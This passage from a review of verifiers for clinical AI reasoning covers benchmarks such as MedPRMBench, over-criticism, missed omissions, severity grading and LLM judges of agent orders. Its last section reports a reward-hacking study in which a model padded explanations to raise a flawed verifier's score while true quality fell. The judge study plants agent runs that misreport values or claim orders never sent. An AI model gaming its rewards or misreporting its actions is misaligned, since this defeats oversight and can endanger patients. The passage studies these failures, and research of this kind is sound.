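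MedPRMBench also has matched pairs, so the same test is possible there. Suppose a verifier gets a pair right if it flags the first error in the corrupted chain and nothing in the clean one. The trained PRM flags the first error in 92.3% of pairs and leaves the clean chain unflagged in 98.0%, so it gets at least 90.3% of pairs right. This minimum can't be calculated for the prompted critics because their clean-chain rates are missing.

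### More deliberation, more false alarms

False alarms are also common outside clinical notes. *MedFact* (He, Huang and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 models on 2,116 Chinese medical texts, mostly from an encyclopedia and the rest from question-and-answer pages and forums. Half the texts are correct and half contain one factual error. Three licensed medical professionals annotated them. The models often flagged correct information as wrong, which the paper calls "over-criticism".

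They then tried methods meant to improve reasoning. In multi-agent debate, several copies of a model exchange arguments until their answers match. MDAgents uses more copies for harder questions. Retrieval gives the model related reference texts to read first. The false-alarm rates below can be calculated from the published precision and recall because the two halves of the set are equal in size.

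| DeepSeek-R1 with | Precision (%) | Recall (%) | Correct texts flagged (%, calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No added method | 54.9 | 91.0 | 75 |
| Multi-agent debate | 53.1 | 95.7 | 84 |
| MDAgents | 54.1 | 97.7 | 83 |
| Retrieval of three texts | 63.9 | 87.0 | 49 |

Debate raised the share of correct texts flagged by almost ten points, although precision fell by less than two. Recall rose by less than five points, so the debating models were worse at distinguishing correct texts from incorrect ones, as well as more likely to flag a text. He and colleagues suggest that an agent visibly contributes to the discussion when it proposes a new error, but not when it agrees with a correct text. This explanation is plausible, but they did not test it.

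They also report that longer reasoning makes over-criticism worse. The evidence for this is weaker, because forcing two smaller models to reason for longer raised one model's error-detection F1 score and lowered the other's, each by less than a point.

Retrieval cut false alarms by about a third, but the reference texts came from the same collection as the test texts. Retrieval from general medical literature helped less when models had to locate the error.

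The false-alarm rates are probably higher than they would be on ordinary texts, because He and colleagues removed every text that all seven of their filtering models, including DeepSeek-R1, classified correctly. This removed many of the easiest correct texts. The comparison between methods is more reliable than the rates themselves, because every method was tested on the same texts.

### How many flags would be right

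As the earlier calculation for the trained PRM showed, most of a verifier's flags can be wrong when errors are rare. Let p be the prevalence, here the share of steps that are wrong. With R for error recall and A for correct-step acceptance,

share of flags that are right = p × R / (p × R + (1 − p) × (1 − A))

The table extends the calculation to GPT-5.4 and to a prevalence of 1%, again assuming the same error recall and acceptance as on MedPRMBench's corrupted chains.

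| Share of steps that are wrong | Trained PRM: flags that are right | GPT-5.4: flags that are right |
|---|---|---|
| 37% (MedPRMBench) | 90% | 65% |
| 5% | 45% | 14% |
| 1% | 14% | 3% |

If 1% of steps are wrong, a thousand steps contain ten errors, and either verifier would catch about eight. The PRM would also raise about 48 false alarms, and GPT-5.4 about 254. A doctor using GPT-5.4 would have to check more than 30 flags for each real error it caught.

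The clean-chain results are a good reason to doubt the assumption, at least for the PRM. If 1% of steps were wrong and the errors were spread evenly, about 92% of chains of 8.4 steps would contain no error, so the PRM's behaviour on clean chains would matter most. If each of the 130 clean chains with an alarm had just one, the PRM would have flagged only 0.24% of clean steps. At that rate, about 76% of its flags would be right, instead of 14%. If it had flagged every step in those chains, about 28% of its flags would be right.

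These more hopeful figures assume that the PRM accepts other sound reasoning as readily as the benchmark's clean chains, and that it catches natural errors as often as planted ones. Its lower error recall on ProcessBench suggests that the second assumption may not hold. Even this rough correction is impossible for GPT-5.4 without a clean-chain rate. The 3% figure could be far too pessimistic.

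## Which clinical errors are missed, and how severity is graded

The PRM that Zheng and colleagues trained misses about a quarter of the wrong steps in MedPRMBench's corrupted chains. Whether that is acceptable depends on which steps it misses, because a missed drug allergy can kill a patient, while a redundant scan mostly wastes time and money.

### Two ways to report by error type

The benchmark's main breakdown has one slice per error type. Each slice includes every corrupted chain that contains that type, and its score covers all the steps in those chains, including steps with other kinds of error. The trained PRM scores between 84.1 and 89.3 across the slices, so it looks about equally good at all 14 types.

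A verifier's score on the slice for one error type doesn't isolate how well it detects that type, because the score counts every error in the slice's chains. Suppose a ten-step chain has two altered numbers and one missing prerequisite. A verifier catches both numbers, misses the prerequisite and raises no false alarms. The chain belongs to the slices for both error types, and in each it gets an error recall of 67% and a PRMScore of 0.867, even though the verifier found every error of one type and none of the other. Chains in MedPRMBench typically contain several types of error, so the slices share a lot of their content.

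Attributed recall counts only the steps that physicians assigned to a given error type. In the example, it is 100% for altered numbers and 0% for missing prerequisites. For the trained PRM, it ranges from 53.4% to 97.5%.

| Error type | Example from the benchmark's definitions | Attributed recall (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Missing prerequisite | Recommending a contrast CT scan without mentioning kidney function | 53.4 |
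| Wrong medical fact | Recommending amoxicillin despite a documented penicillin allergy | 67.2 |
| Missed safety check | Recommending a high-dose anti-inflammatory for a patient on warfarin | 68.8 |
| Altered number | Confusing milligrams with micrograms | 97.5 |

False-alarm rates can't be calculated for each error type to balance attributed recall, because correct steps have no error type. Attributed recall should therefore always be reported with an overall acceptance rate, which is 95.2% for the trained PRM.

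The error types also overlap. Ignoring a documented allergy is an example of a wrong medical fact, prescribing without asking about allergies is an example of a missing prerequisite, and the definition of a missed safety check also covers allergies. Part of the difference between 53.4% and 68.8% may therefore come from which label the physicians chose, but label choice is unlikely to explain why both figures are so far below 97.5%.

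Some differences between error types are large enough to show up even in the slices. GPT-5.4 flags 81.4% of the wrong steps in chains with a false medical fact, but only 60.3% in chains with a redundant step. A critic asked whether a step is correct could reasonably accept one that orders a needless MRI for obvious appendicitis, since nothing in the sentence is false. The trained PRM flags 78.7% of wrong steps in the redundancy slice, presumably because its training data counted redundant steps as errors.

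### Why absences are hard to catch

A verifier can often compare an altered number with the case. When a prerequisite is missing, the error label goes on a step that remains, such as the order for a contrast scan, which may be sensible in itself. Detecting the error requires knowing that the scan calls for a kidney function check and finding that no earlier step includes one.

MedPRMBench's pipeline also filters out omissions that leave the rest of the chain unchanged. If a model only deleted a step, the program that compares the two chains would find no new or reworded step and would discard the corrupted chain. Omissions in the benchmark therefore come with some change in wording that a verifier might notice. Omissions that a model makes in its own reasoning may leave no such clue, so 53.4% could well be too high for them.

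The PRM also misses errors that are stated explicitly, catching only 67.2% of false medical facts. Rereading the case often doesn't help, because detecting these errors requires medical knowledge.

The best evidence that omissions are a separate problem comes from clinical notes. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) studied AI scribes, which draft a note from the transcript of a consultation. Developers often use a second model, called a judge, to check the note against the transcript. The study measured how well judges detect omissions.

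Clinicians' own notes couldn't serve as the test's answer key, because all 98 that the team audited differed from their transcripts in at least one material way. The team instead extracted the facts from each transcript, repaired the note to match, and then made a flawed copy by removing one fact or by adding or altering content. Removing a fact completely was difficult because notes can state the same fact more than once, and only 71 of 126 attempts passed verification. The main test set has 293 pairs with an omission and 202 with added or altered content.

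Fox and colleagues first measured how often a judge rated the flawed note below its clean version, counting ties as half, so guessing gives 0.5. Eight judge designs scored between 0.79 and 0.94 on added or altered content and between 0.50 and 0.63 on omissions. The designs differed in whether the prompt asked about completeness, whether the judge gave a verdict or a score, and whether it answered once or eight times.

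In real use, a judge evaluates a single note without a paired version to compare it with. None of the eight designs was usable for detecting omissions under those conditions. The first two rows of the table show the verdict-based and score-based designs that did best on paired notes.

| Method | Notes with an omission flagged (%) | Clean notes flagged (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Yes-or-no verdict, eight votes | 42.3 | 32.1 |
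| Score out of ten, eight votes | 8.3 | 6.5 |
| Fact list, with a check on each fact | 24.6 | 2.7 |
| One prompt that lists facts and then checks them | 36.9 | 6.2 |

Fox and colleagues attribute this to the question "is anything missing?", which gives the model nothing to check, because it can quote an invented symptom but not an absent one. The methods in the last two rows avoid this problem by replacing the open question with many closed ones. They list the facts in the transcript, then look for each one in the note. In the third row, the model that makes the list isn't given the note. In the fourth, a single prompt, written by an automatic prompt optimiser, tells the model to do both steps.

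Another experiment separated the effect of the list from the effect of the closed questions. When an ordinary judge was given the list but still asked for one overall score, its result on a held-out set of pairs rose from 0.570 to 0.634. With a separate verdict on every fact, the result was 0.786.

The eight basic designs ran with no reasoning budget, so their scores may understate what they can do. With a large budget, one of them rose from 0.570 to 0.670 on the same pairs, about half the distance to the per-fact method. Another model family also did somewhat better on single notes. But the gap between omissions and other errors remained in both cases. Physicians may not show the same gap, since Fox and colleagues cite an earlier study of AI-drafted patient messages in which physicians caught roughly a quarter to a third of the errors, whether or not they were omissions.

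The better methods still miss most omissions, and they miss nearly all of them when the omitted fact still appears under another heading in the note. The single prompt caught four of 57 such cases, and the fact list caught none.

In this approach, the transcript supplies the facts that belong in a note. A critic of clinical reasoning could borrow the approach, but it would have to use medical knowledge to list the checks a sound plan requires, because the case description doesn't state them. That seems feasible for checks such as kidney function before contrast dye or allergies before an antibiotic. It is harder when the omission is a diagnosis that the critic itself wouldn't generate.

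### What an average can hide

Zheng and colleagues left one type of error out of the training data at a time to test how much each type contributes. Including items with missed safety checks raised recall on those errors by 20.21 percentage points, but raised PRMScore by only 0.57.

The two figures are compatible because safety errors are a small part of the total. Physicians labeled about 1,900 of the roughly 22,100 wrong steps in the test set as safety errors. Catching another 20% of these would add about 380 caught errors, or 1.7% of all wrong steps. That would raise PRMScore by about 0.8 points if nothing else changes. The standard deviation of PRMScore across three training runs of the full model was 0.4, so a developer who looked only at this score could easily mistake the improvement for noise.

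The improvement also came with more false alarms. The share of clean chains with a false alarm rose by 1.57 points, or about 100 of the 6,500 chains, and PRMScore doesn't count these. The benchmark gain was nearly four more caught safety errors for each extra clean chain flagged, but that ratio depends on how common safety errors are. If only 2% of chains in a hospital contained a safety error, with one in each, the same changes in detection and false-alarm rates would mean about four more caught errors and 15 more false alarms per 1,000 chains. Many doctors would accept that for a drug allergy, but the decision depends on medical and staffing considerations that an average of F1 scores doesn't measure.

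The experiment also suggests that a PRM may do much worse on kinds of error that its training data lacks. If recall on safety errors with the full training set is the 68.8% given above, it was about 49% without those items. This is a concern because 14 types won't cover everything that goes wrong in clinical reasoning.

Averaging caused the same problem in the clinical notes. The fact-list method checks each note for about 38 facts, so omitting one barely changes the note's coverage. Coverage averaged 95.3% for clean notes and 92.9% for notes with an omission. When Fox and colleagues set a coverage threshold that flagged 2.1% of clean notes, it caught 7.6% of the notes with an omission. Flagging any note that lacked a critical fact caught 20.6% at the same false-alarm rate, using the same verdicts.

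### How MedPRMBench grades severity

That rule depends on knowing which facts are critical. MedPRMBench has severity information as well, in the form of a continuous score and a grade of Minor, Moderate, Major or Critical for each corrupted chain. The score is

severity = 0.35 × share of steps affected + 0.35 × harm level of the edited step + 0.30 × weight of the error type

The pipeline assigns the step one of four harm levels, which convert to 1.0, 0.7, 0.4 or 0.1. For generated chains, this value can be adjusted based on the step's position in the argument graph. The type weights range from 0.2 for redundant steps to 1.0 for missed safety checks.

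A missed safety check that affects one step of ten, at a step with the highest harm level, scores 0.035 + 0.35 + 0.30 = 0.685. In a four-step chain, the same error scores 0.74, although the danger to the patient hasn't changed. A false medical fact that affects six of ten steps, starting from a step one harm level lower, scores 0.695, more than the missed check in the ten-step chain.

The type weights cause similar problems. Altered numbers have a weight of 0.5 and invented findings 0.7, so a thousandfold overdose gets a lower weight than an invented but harmless detail of the patient's history. An allergy error could get 0.7, 0.8 or 1.0, depending on which of three overlapping types it is assigned to.

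A separate fixed rule assigns the four grades, also using these construction notes. The grade depends on how much of the chain changed, how dangerous the pipeline rated the edited step, and what type of error was inserted. No physician assessed what would happen to the patient if a doctor acted on the chain. Zheng and colleagues state that the grades describe how the errors were built and are not ratings of clinical harm. The grades can still help sort the data, but the percentage of "critical" errors a verifier catches is weak evidence of how well it catches clinically dangerous ones.

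The grades are also concentrated at the top, with 97.3% of the 6,500 test items graded Critical (3,318) or Major (3,008). Only 157 are Moderate and 17 are Minor. The harm-level annotations are probably one cause. Most steps in the shoulder chain have the second-highest harm level, although the question is only about which structure usually breaks. The pipeline also deliberately places safety and prerequisite errors in steps with high harm levels.

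With only 17 Minor items, a detection rate of 50% would have a margin of error of about 24 points either way, so comparing Minor with Critical errors is nearly useless. There are enough Major and Critical items to compare, but the severity grade depends partly on the type of error, so a verifier could do worse on Critical items simply because it is bad at finding missed safety checks.

Severity ratings can be improved with extra work. Fox and colleagues found that two language models barely agreed beyond chance (kappa 0.18) when they graded the importance of the same facts without guidance. With a written rubric, two models reached 0.66, though the models and the facts were partly different. A clinician from outside the study then used the rubric to grade 12 findings without seeing the existing grades. Nine grades matched exactly and the other three were one level apart.

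The line between "critical" and the next grade down remained uncertain. A physician on the team re-graded ten facts that the pipeline had graded critical and reported as missing. All ten were clinically material, but the physician, grading blind, agreed that only one was critical. After reviewing the cases again with the pipeline's grades in view, the physician agreed on six of the ten.

### The Hard Subset

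Zheng and colleagues also used the severity score to select the Hard Subset, 700 test items meant to challenge the strongest critics. An item qualifies if GPT-4o-mini failed the original question all eight times, the planted error leaves the final answer unchanged, and no wrong step contains more than one type of error. From the qualifying items, they took the 700 with the lowest severity scores.

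Eight of the nine large models accessed over the internet have a lower PRMScore on this subset than on the full test, and the ninth, DeepSeek-V3.2, has the same score on both. The average drop is 1.5 points. GPT-5.4 drops from 75.4 to 72.8, and Gemini 3.1 Pro drops the most, by 3.5 points.

These declines are small for a set designed to be hard, and part of them may come from how PRMScore is calculated. The severity score rises with the share of steps affected, so choosing the lowest scores tends to select chains with fewer wrong steps, and PRMScore usually falls when wrong steps become rarer. If GPT-5.4 kept the same error recall and correct-step acceptance, a drop in the share of wrong steps from 37% to about 28% would account for its whole decline. This effect can't fully explain every model's result, because DeepSeek-V3.2 should have lost points in the same way. Publishing error recall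 and correct-step acceptance for the subset would show how much of each change comes from the metric.

The selection also favours error types with low weights, such as redundant steps, on which GPT-5.4 does poorly. A low score on the Hard Subset is therefore weak evidence that a model misses dangerous mistakes. A more useful stress test for a hospital would collect errors that are hard to notice and that physicians consider serious.

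### Counting errors by harm

In its definition of a missed safety check, MedPRMBench calls for PRMs to treat safety as a veto and give the lowest scores to steps with potentially fatal errors. PRMScore, however, doesn't weight errors by severity. Suppose a ten-step plan has two errors: step 3 orders a second ultrasound that can't change the treatment, and step 7 prescribes amoxicillin to a patient with a documented penicillin allergy. A critic that flags only the ultrasound gets a PRMScore of 0.804, and so does a critic that flags only the amoxicillin.

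A simple remedy is to weight each wrong step by its harm:

harm-weighted recall = total weight of caught errors / total weight of all errors

With a weight of 1 for the allergy error and 0.1 for the ultrasound error, the critic that catches the allergy error scores 91% and the other scores 9%. These weights need evidence. Physicians would have to rate each error under a written rubric without seeing the pipeline's grade, and at least two would have to rate a shared sample so that readers could see how closely they agree.

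Severity alone isn't enough to grade a missed error, because risk also depends on likelihood. *Risk Management for Mitigating Benchmark Failure Modes* (2025) uses the common definition of risk as severity times likelihood. For a clinical error, the relevant likelihood is the chance that the mistake reaches the patient after the critic misses it. A pharmacist or the prescribing software may well stop the amoxicillin, whereas a needless ultrasound is likely to go ahead. If the allergy error were 100 times as harmful as the ultrasound but reached the patient 5% of the time instead of 50%, its expected harm would be only ten times as great. These numbers are invented, and the real ones will differ between hospitals.

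False alarms need a weight too, or a critic that flags every step would have perfect harm-weighted recall. One way is to add up the expected harm of the missed errors and a fixed cost for each false alarm:

total cost = Σ (severity × likelihood of reaching the patient) + k × number of false alarms

The sum runs over the missed errors, and k is the burden of having a doctor check a correct step, measured on the same scale as severity. A clinic with a pharmacist on hand and little spare time would choose different values from an emergency department at night, and the two might prefer different critics. If a benchmark published a physician's harm rating for every wrong step along with each critic's verdicts, both could work out which critic suits them.

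## What a high score shows about safety in use

A hospital that picks a verifier by its benchmark score assumes that the verifier compares each step with the patient's case, that planted errors resemble real ones, that catching them leads to better decisions, and that the verifier will be given the evidence that would expose a mistake. There is now some evidence on each assumption, and most of it is less encouraging than the scores.

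### Whether the verifier reads the case

The invented AFP result is an error only because the case contains no such result. But a verifier might flag steps like this without using the case, if the language models that wrote the errors left traces in the wording. Zheng and colleagues tested for such traces with a very simple classifier that counts the words in a single step, with no access to the case or the rest of the chain. It reaches a PRMScore of 67.6 on a matched set of correct and wrong steps.

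Thirteen of the 20 prompted critics, including Gemini 3.1 Pro, have a lower PRMScore in the benchmark's main results table than the classifier has on the matched set, but the comparison isn't valid. The main table covers every step in the corrupted chains, 37% of them wrong, while the matched set is a selection with its own mix of correct and wrong steps. The classifier also learned from labelled steps which words go with errors. The critics got no such training and had to rely on medical knowledge from their earlier training.

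The test shows that wording alone partly reveals which steps are wrong. If half the steps in the matched set are wrong, guessing would score 50, and the classifier's score of 67.6 means it gets about two in three steps right. Some of these wording clues are legitimate, since one of the 14 error types is defined partly by its overconfident tone. The trained PRM learned from thousands of chains made by the same pipeline, so it could easily have picked up the same clues, though it may also have learned to check the medical content.

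In a second test, Zheng and colleagues changed the case itself, replacing each item's question with an unrelated one from the same source, of similar length and with the same number of answer options. They left the reasoning chains unchanged, ran the trained PRM again, and counted how often its verdict on a step stayed the same.

| Steps | Verdicts unchanged after the swap (%) |
|---|---|
| All steps | 96.7 |
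| Steps in corrupted chains | 95.4 |
| Steps in clean chains (calculated) | 98.0 |
| Steps labelled wrong for this patient's context | 96.6 |
| Steps labelled as missed safety checks | 92.7 |

The figure in the fourth row proves little on its own, although it looks bad for the PRM because these steps are wrong only for the particular patient, as when a child gets an adult dose. If the new question is about an adult with a different disease, the dose is still wrong for another reason, and a verifier that read every word would still flag it. The figure also includes errors that the PRM missed both times.

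The clean chains are more revealing. The PRM originally flagged at most about 2% of their steps, and 2% of its verdicts changed after the swap, so it still accepted roughly 96% or more, even though the chains now described the symptoms and scans of a patient who was no longer in the question. The right acceptance rate is unknown, because many steps state general medical facts that are true whoever the patient is, but it is very unlikely to be near 96%.

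Zheng and colleagues point out that the original labels no longer apply once the question has changed. They therefore report only how far the scores moved, and refer readers to error recall on the original cases for evidence about accuracy. They are right that the swap can't show how many errors the PRM would miss, but it can help show whether a verifier needs the case to score well on this benchmark. The original labels are the right comparison for that question, and a PRM given the wrong patient can reproduce them almost as well as one given the right patient. Its AUROC falls only from 0.978 to 0.964 overall, and from 0.952 to 0.934 on corrupted chains alone.

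One partial explanation is that the chains repeat much of the case, so a verifier can find some contradictions without using the question. The PRM was also trained only on chains paired with their own cases, which did little to teach it to spot a mismatched question. Missing such a mismatch would still be a safety risk in a hospital where reasoning about one patient might end up in another patient's record.

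Mathematics PRMs have a similar weakness. In *Reward Models Identify Consistency, Not Causality*, Xu, Dong and colleagues (2025) deleted the question and found that the solutions' scores changed little. When they used one of these models to pick the best of 16 solutions, average accuracy was 66.5% with the question and 66.1% without it. Changing the numbers in the question affected the scores much more, which suggests that the question does matter when it openly contradicts the solution. Xu and colleagues conclude that the scores mainly reflect whether the reasoning is internally consistent.

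A better test for medicine would change a single fact in the case. For example, adding an AFP result to the teratoma case would make step 5 of the corrupted chain correct, so a verifier that uses the case should stop flagging it. Physicians would have to relabel the edited items, but a few hundred would probably be enough. The test would also be worth running on the prompted critics, which never trained on the pipeline's wording and may depend on the case much more than the PRM does.

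### Planted errors and real ones

Zheng and colleagues found that the PRM catches 81.3% of wrong steps in chains based on expert-written reasoning and 69.1% in chains generated by a model. If it had merely learned to recognise text that a language model had tampered with, it might have done better on the generated chains. Four of the six open critics they tested also caught more errors in the chains based on expert-written reasoning.

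| Verifier | Expert-written chains: error recall (%) | Generated chains: error recall (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Trained PRM (Qwen3-8B) | 81.3 | 69.1 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B | 47.3 | 30.0 |
| Qwen3-8B as critic | 65.5 | 54.3 |
| HuatuoGPT-o1-8B | 43.6 | 35.4 |
| Meerkat-8B | 40.0 | 35.9 |
| QwQ-32B | 83.9 | 87.9 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 73.1 | 77.2 |

Zheng and colleagues conclude that detection is more than recognising corrupted generated text. That answers one concern fairly, but critics could still be finding errors through changes in style. Language models wrote the errors in both the expert-written and the generated chains. An altered sentence may be easier to spot among a doctor's terse notes than in a generated chain, where the surrounding text is also a model's prose. The higher recall on expert-written chains is consistent with critics using style to find the errors.

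The difference could also have other causes. The two groups come from different question sets, and a verifier may have higher error recall in one group only because it flags more steps there. Having physicians write some of the errors by hand would separate the effect of writing style from the effect of the error itself.

Neither group contains mistakes that a model made on its own while trying to answer a question. Zheng and colleagues say that performance on such errors remains untested, and that the benchmark shouldn't be the only basis for putting a verifier into use. *EviGen* (2026) describes a system that writes clinical rationales. Its step verifier has an AUROC of 0.978 on planted errors, the same figure as the trained PRM on MedPRMBench. The paper acknowledges that planted errors can't fully establish how the verifier does on rationales that a model writes naturally. Labelling the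 steps in such rationales takes experts, so the study used a model as judge to rank whole rationales instead.

The study of AI scribes comes closest to a direct measurement. Fox and colleagues gave the same judge two sets of paired notes with added or altered content. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing, the judge scored 0.939 on errors they had constructed and 0.827 on errors from MEDEC, the benchmark of clinical notes. People with medical training prepared the MEDEC errors, but these were also planted, so the gap between constructed and natural errors could be larger.

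They also ran their omission detectors on real notes from commercial scribes. With the rules they had set on the benchmark, detection and false alarms both rose steeply. By the pipeline's count, the real notes were missing an average of 2.0 facts, compared with 1.1 in the constructed set. After they set new thresholds, their optimised prompt still caught more omissions than an ordinary judge, with half the false alarms. The benchmark results therefore showed which method was better but did not predict the error rates on real notes. I expect the same of MedPRMBench: a 20-point gap between two critics is more likely to persist in a hospital than either critic's error recall is to stay the same.

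*Mycelium* (2026), a study of many benchmarks for detecting invented content, describes test sets that fall between planted and natural errors. Their designers create conditions that make mistakes likely and then let the model make them. One such set withholds the text that a model needs to answer a question. A medical version could remove the kidney results from a case and ask a model for a treatment plan. The model would sometimes ask for the test and sometimes wrongly assume a normal result, and those wrong assumptions would be its own errors. Such a set would contain too many errors of one kind to represent ordinary use, but the errors would not carry a second model's style.

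Results on natural errors suggest that a hospital should measure a verifier's precision for itself. In *Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines* (2026), a verifier checked the individual claims in a model's answers about European heart guidelines, and a second stage corrected the claims the verifier rejected. An audit found that fewer than half of the rejected claims were hallucinations. The system still helped, since the audit counted 284 true hallucinations at first pass but found genuine errors in only 32 final answers, or 1.7%. The correction stage had introduced about a third of those errors. A program can recheck many sound claims in this way, but doing so might be impractical for a doctor reading every flag.

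### Whether the scores lead to better answers

Developers can also use a verifier to choose among several attempts at the same question. Zheng and colleagues had three open models answer MedQA and MedMCQA questions, with 64 chains per question, and compared three ways of choosing an answer. Majority vote takes the most common answer and needs no verifier. Best-of-N takes the answer from the chain with the highest PRM score. Weighted voting counts every chain but gives more weight to those with higher PRM scores.

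Best-of-N did worse than majority vote in five of the six combinations of model and question set. Weighted voting beat majority vote in all six, by 0.24 to 1.10 percentage points. Only the largest gain, for the UltraMedical model on MedQA, remained statistically significant after correction for six comparisons. That gain is about 14 more correct answers on MedQA's 1,273 test questions.

The first version of the paper reported a much larger benefit, 3.2 to 6.7 points, almost entirely because it used a different baseline. It compared weighted voting with the accuracy of a single answer, so the benefit it attributed to the PRM included everything gained by sampling 64 answers and taking a vote. The table shows the first version's results, averaged over the two question sets.

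| Model answering | Single answer (%) | Majority vote (%) | Vote with PRM (%) | Gain over single answer | Gain over majority vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 66.5 | 69.2 | 69.7 | 3.2 | 0.5 |
| Meerkat-8B | 63.1 | 69.1 | 69.8 | 6.7 | 0.7 |
| UltraMedical-8B | 69.4 | 72.3 | 73.1 | 3.7 | 0.9 |

Majority vote alone accounts for 76% to 90% of the reported gain. Compared with majority vote, which is the right baseline, the process reward model adds less than a point on average, and the two versions of the paper give fairly similar results.

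Best-of-N is a harsh test because one mistake by the PRM can decide the outcome. Suppose 63 chains give the correct answer with scores up to 0.94, and one gives a wrong answer with a score of 0.95. Best-of-N picks the wrong answer, while either kind of vote picks the right one. Adding more chains gives the PRM more chances to overrate a bad one.

A PRM could do poorly in this experiment and still be good at checking steps. *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) argues that models often reach correct answers by flawed reasoning, and that judging a PRM by the final answers it selects favors PRMs that accept such reasoning. A good verifier should reject the teratoma chain for its invented AFP result, even though the diagnosis is right, and it would lose a point here for doing so. Answer selection and step checking are different tasks, and success at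 one is weak evidence of success at the other. Neither task measures what happens to patients, because the questions come from exams.

### What the verifier gets to see

MedPRMBench gives every verifier the full case. In a hospital, the reasoning may refer to a record that the verifier can't open, and models increasingly act on that record by ordering drugs and tests. *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?* (Ghafouri, 2026) measured how much the available evidence matters when one model judges another's actions.

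The study uses MedAgentBench, a simulated hospital record system with 100 de-identified patients and 300 tasks written by physicians. Ghafouri added 15 tasks in which an agent has to replace a patient's magnesium or potassium. Two open models attempted every task twice. A run counted as correct only if it passed both the benchmark's grader and a stricter program that checks the steps against a set of rules. Of the 193 correct runs, 137 came from the agents and 56 from scripts. Nearly all the correct runs that order medication are scripted.

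Ghafouri then made 416 faulty copies, each with one error of a known kind. In some, the agent acts on the wrong patient, multiplies or divides a dose by ten, or skips a laboratory check that should come before an order. In others, it misreports a value from the record or claims to have placed an order it never sent. Six open models judged the correct and faulty runs separately.

The main measure is paired discrimination, written Δ. Among n pairs, let b₁₀ be the number in which a judge flags only the faulty run, and b₀₁ the number in which it flags only the correct one. Then

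Δ = (b₁₀ − b₀₁) / n

This score equals the share of faulty runs flagged minus the share of their correct counterparts flagged. In the terms used for matched clinical notes, it is the both-correct rate minus the reversed rate. A perfect judge scores 1, and a judge that flags every run or flags runs at random scores 0.

Each judge saw the runs with four different amounts of evidence. The figures below are averages over the six judges when they were told to examine every step.

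| What the judge sees | Δ when the error leaves the final answer unchanged | Δ when it changes the final answer | Correct runs flagged (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task and final answer | −0.01 | 0.00 | 54 |
| The above and the agent's actions | 0.46 | 0.16 | 39 |
| The above and the record system's responses | 0.81 | 0.68 | 7 |
| The above and the agent's reasoning | 0.81 | 0.59 | 6 |

When the judges saw only the final answer, they couldn't tell faulty runs from correct ones. This is unavoidable when an error leaves the answer unchanged, because both versions look identical to the judge. Under a more general instruction, the judges flagged 56% of correct runs. They also flagged 89% of the twelve errors that Ghafouri's rules class as most dangerous, although they couldn't see any of those errors. Reporting only the 89% would make these judges look quite safe.

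Letting prompted judges see the record system's responses as well as the actions raised overall discrimination by 0.39, about half of the total improvement. This is more encouraging than the question-swap result because it shows that the judges do use clinical evidence when they have it.

Adding the agent's reasoning didn't help overall, and it lowered discrimination on misreported values by 0.18. Perhaps a confident explanation makes a wrong number look right. In nine of 40 reviewed runs that judges had passed as safe, the judges noted in their explanations that a reported value contradicted the record but didn't treat this as a reason to raise a flag.

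The judges also differed from one another. The next table gives their results when they had all the evidence and were instructed to examine every step. The difference between the two flag rates doesn't always equal Δ, because some correct runs belong to more pairs than others.

| Judge | Δ | Faulty runs flagged (%) | Correct runs flagged (%) | Most dangerous errors missed, of 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
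| Gemma 3 27B | 0.81 | 85 | 3 | 0 |
| Qwen3 32B | 0.81 | 89 | 5 | 0 |
| gpt-oss 120B | 0.77 | 96 | 14 | 0 |
| MedGemma 27B | 0.73 | 78 | 3 | 4 |
| gpt-oss 20B | 0.69 | 71 | 1 | 0 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.67 | 87 | 13 | 0 |

All four missed errors in the last column are tenfold overdoses. MedGemma 27B, the only judge with medical training, missed four of the nine such overdoses, while the other five judges caught them all. The average miss rate across the six judges was about 6% for the most dangerous errors, which hides how often MedGemma missed overdoses. On matched clinical notes, MedGemma had done more than twice as well as Gemma 3 27B, the general model of the same size. It did worse than Gemma on orders, so a hospital can't assume that the better checker of notes is also the better checker of orders. Four missed overdoses are enough to rule out relying on MedGemma alone, although nine cases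 are too few to estimate its miss rate precisely.

The benchmark's own grader missed a different kind of error. It caught 91% of all the planted errors but passed all 38 runs with a skipped laboratory check, because it grades answers and orders, which a skipped check doesn't change. The judges flagged 95% of those runs on average, but their discrimination on this kind of error was at most 0.74, so they must also have flagged at least a fifth of the correct counterparts.

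The rule-based program caught all 38 skipped checks but none of the wrong medical codes. When a run counted as caught if either the program or a majority of the judges flagged it, 97% of the planted errors were caught. That figure may overstate the program's ability, since Ghafouri designed its rules and the errors for the same study. Still, a fixed rule such as "no potassium order without a potassium result" takes little compute, is easy to inspect, and covers an omission that a language model might miss. Adding more judges helped less because they tended to miss the same errors. All six together reached a discrimination of about 0.85, compared with 0.81 for the best single judge.

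If 1% of runs contained an error, only 25% of the strongest judge's warnings would be right. If 5% did, 63% would be. The strongest judge appears to be Gemma 3 27B, which has a low false-alarm rate. For gpt-oss 120B, which catches the most errors, only about 6% of warnings would be right at a 1% error rate. That rate is plausible for runs that have already passed another check. Among 587 unmodified runs that the grader accepted, the rule-based program flagged nine, or 1.5%. In all nine, the agent had correctly placed no order but had never looked up the laboratory result that would justify the decision.

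The study is limited because its tasks are short, each faulty run has one planted error, and no clinician reviewed the danger ratings. All the judges are open models, and stronger models might do better with the same evidence. But no judge can detect a skipped check from an answer that would look the same if the check had been done. A verifier's score on MedPRMBench therefore applies, at best, to settings where the verifier is given as much of the case as it gets in the benchmark.

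### Verifiers as training rewards

Developers also use verifiers to train other models. Ghafouri cites Doctor-R1, a clinical agent that learns from a judge's ratings of each turn, including one for safety. A verifier's mistakes matter more in training than in checking finished reasoning, because the model may find whatever the verifier wrongly rewards and produce more of it.

The best-controlled evidence comes from outside medicine. In *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026) trained small language models to explain why a set of access rules allowed or blocked a request. They could compute exactly which features determined each decision, so they knew the true quality of every explanation. One of their flawed verifiers checked whether the cited features were enough to determine the decision, but didn't penalise irrelevant ones.

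The model learned to pad its explanations. In one late example, it cited eight features when three determined the decision. The flawed verifier's score reached 0.940, so anyone watching only that score would have thought training was going well, even though true quality fell from 0.731 to 0.667. Training with the exact measure instead raised true quality to 0.871 on average.

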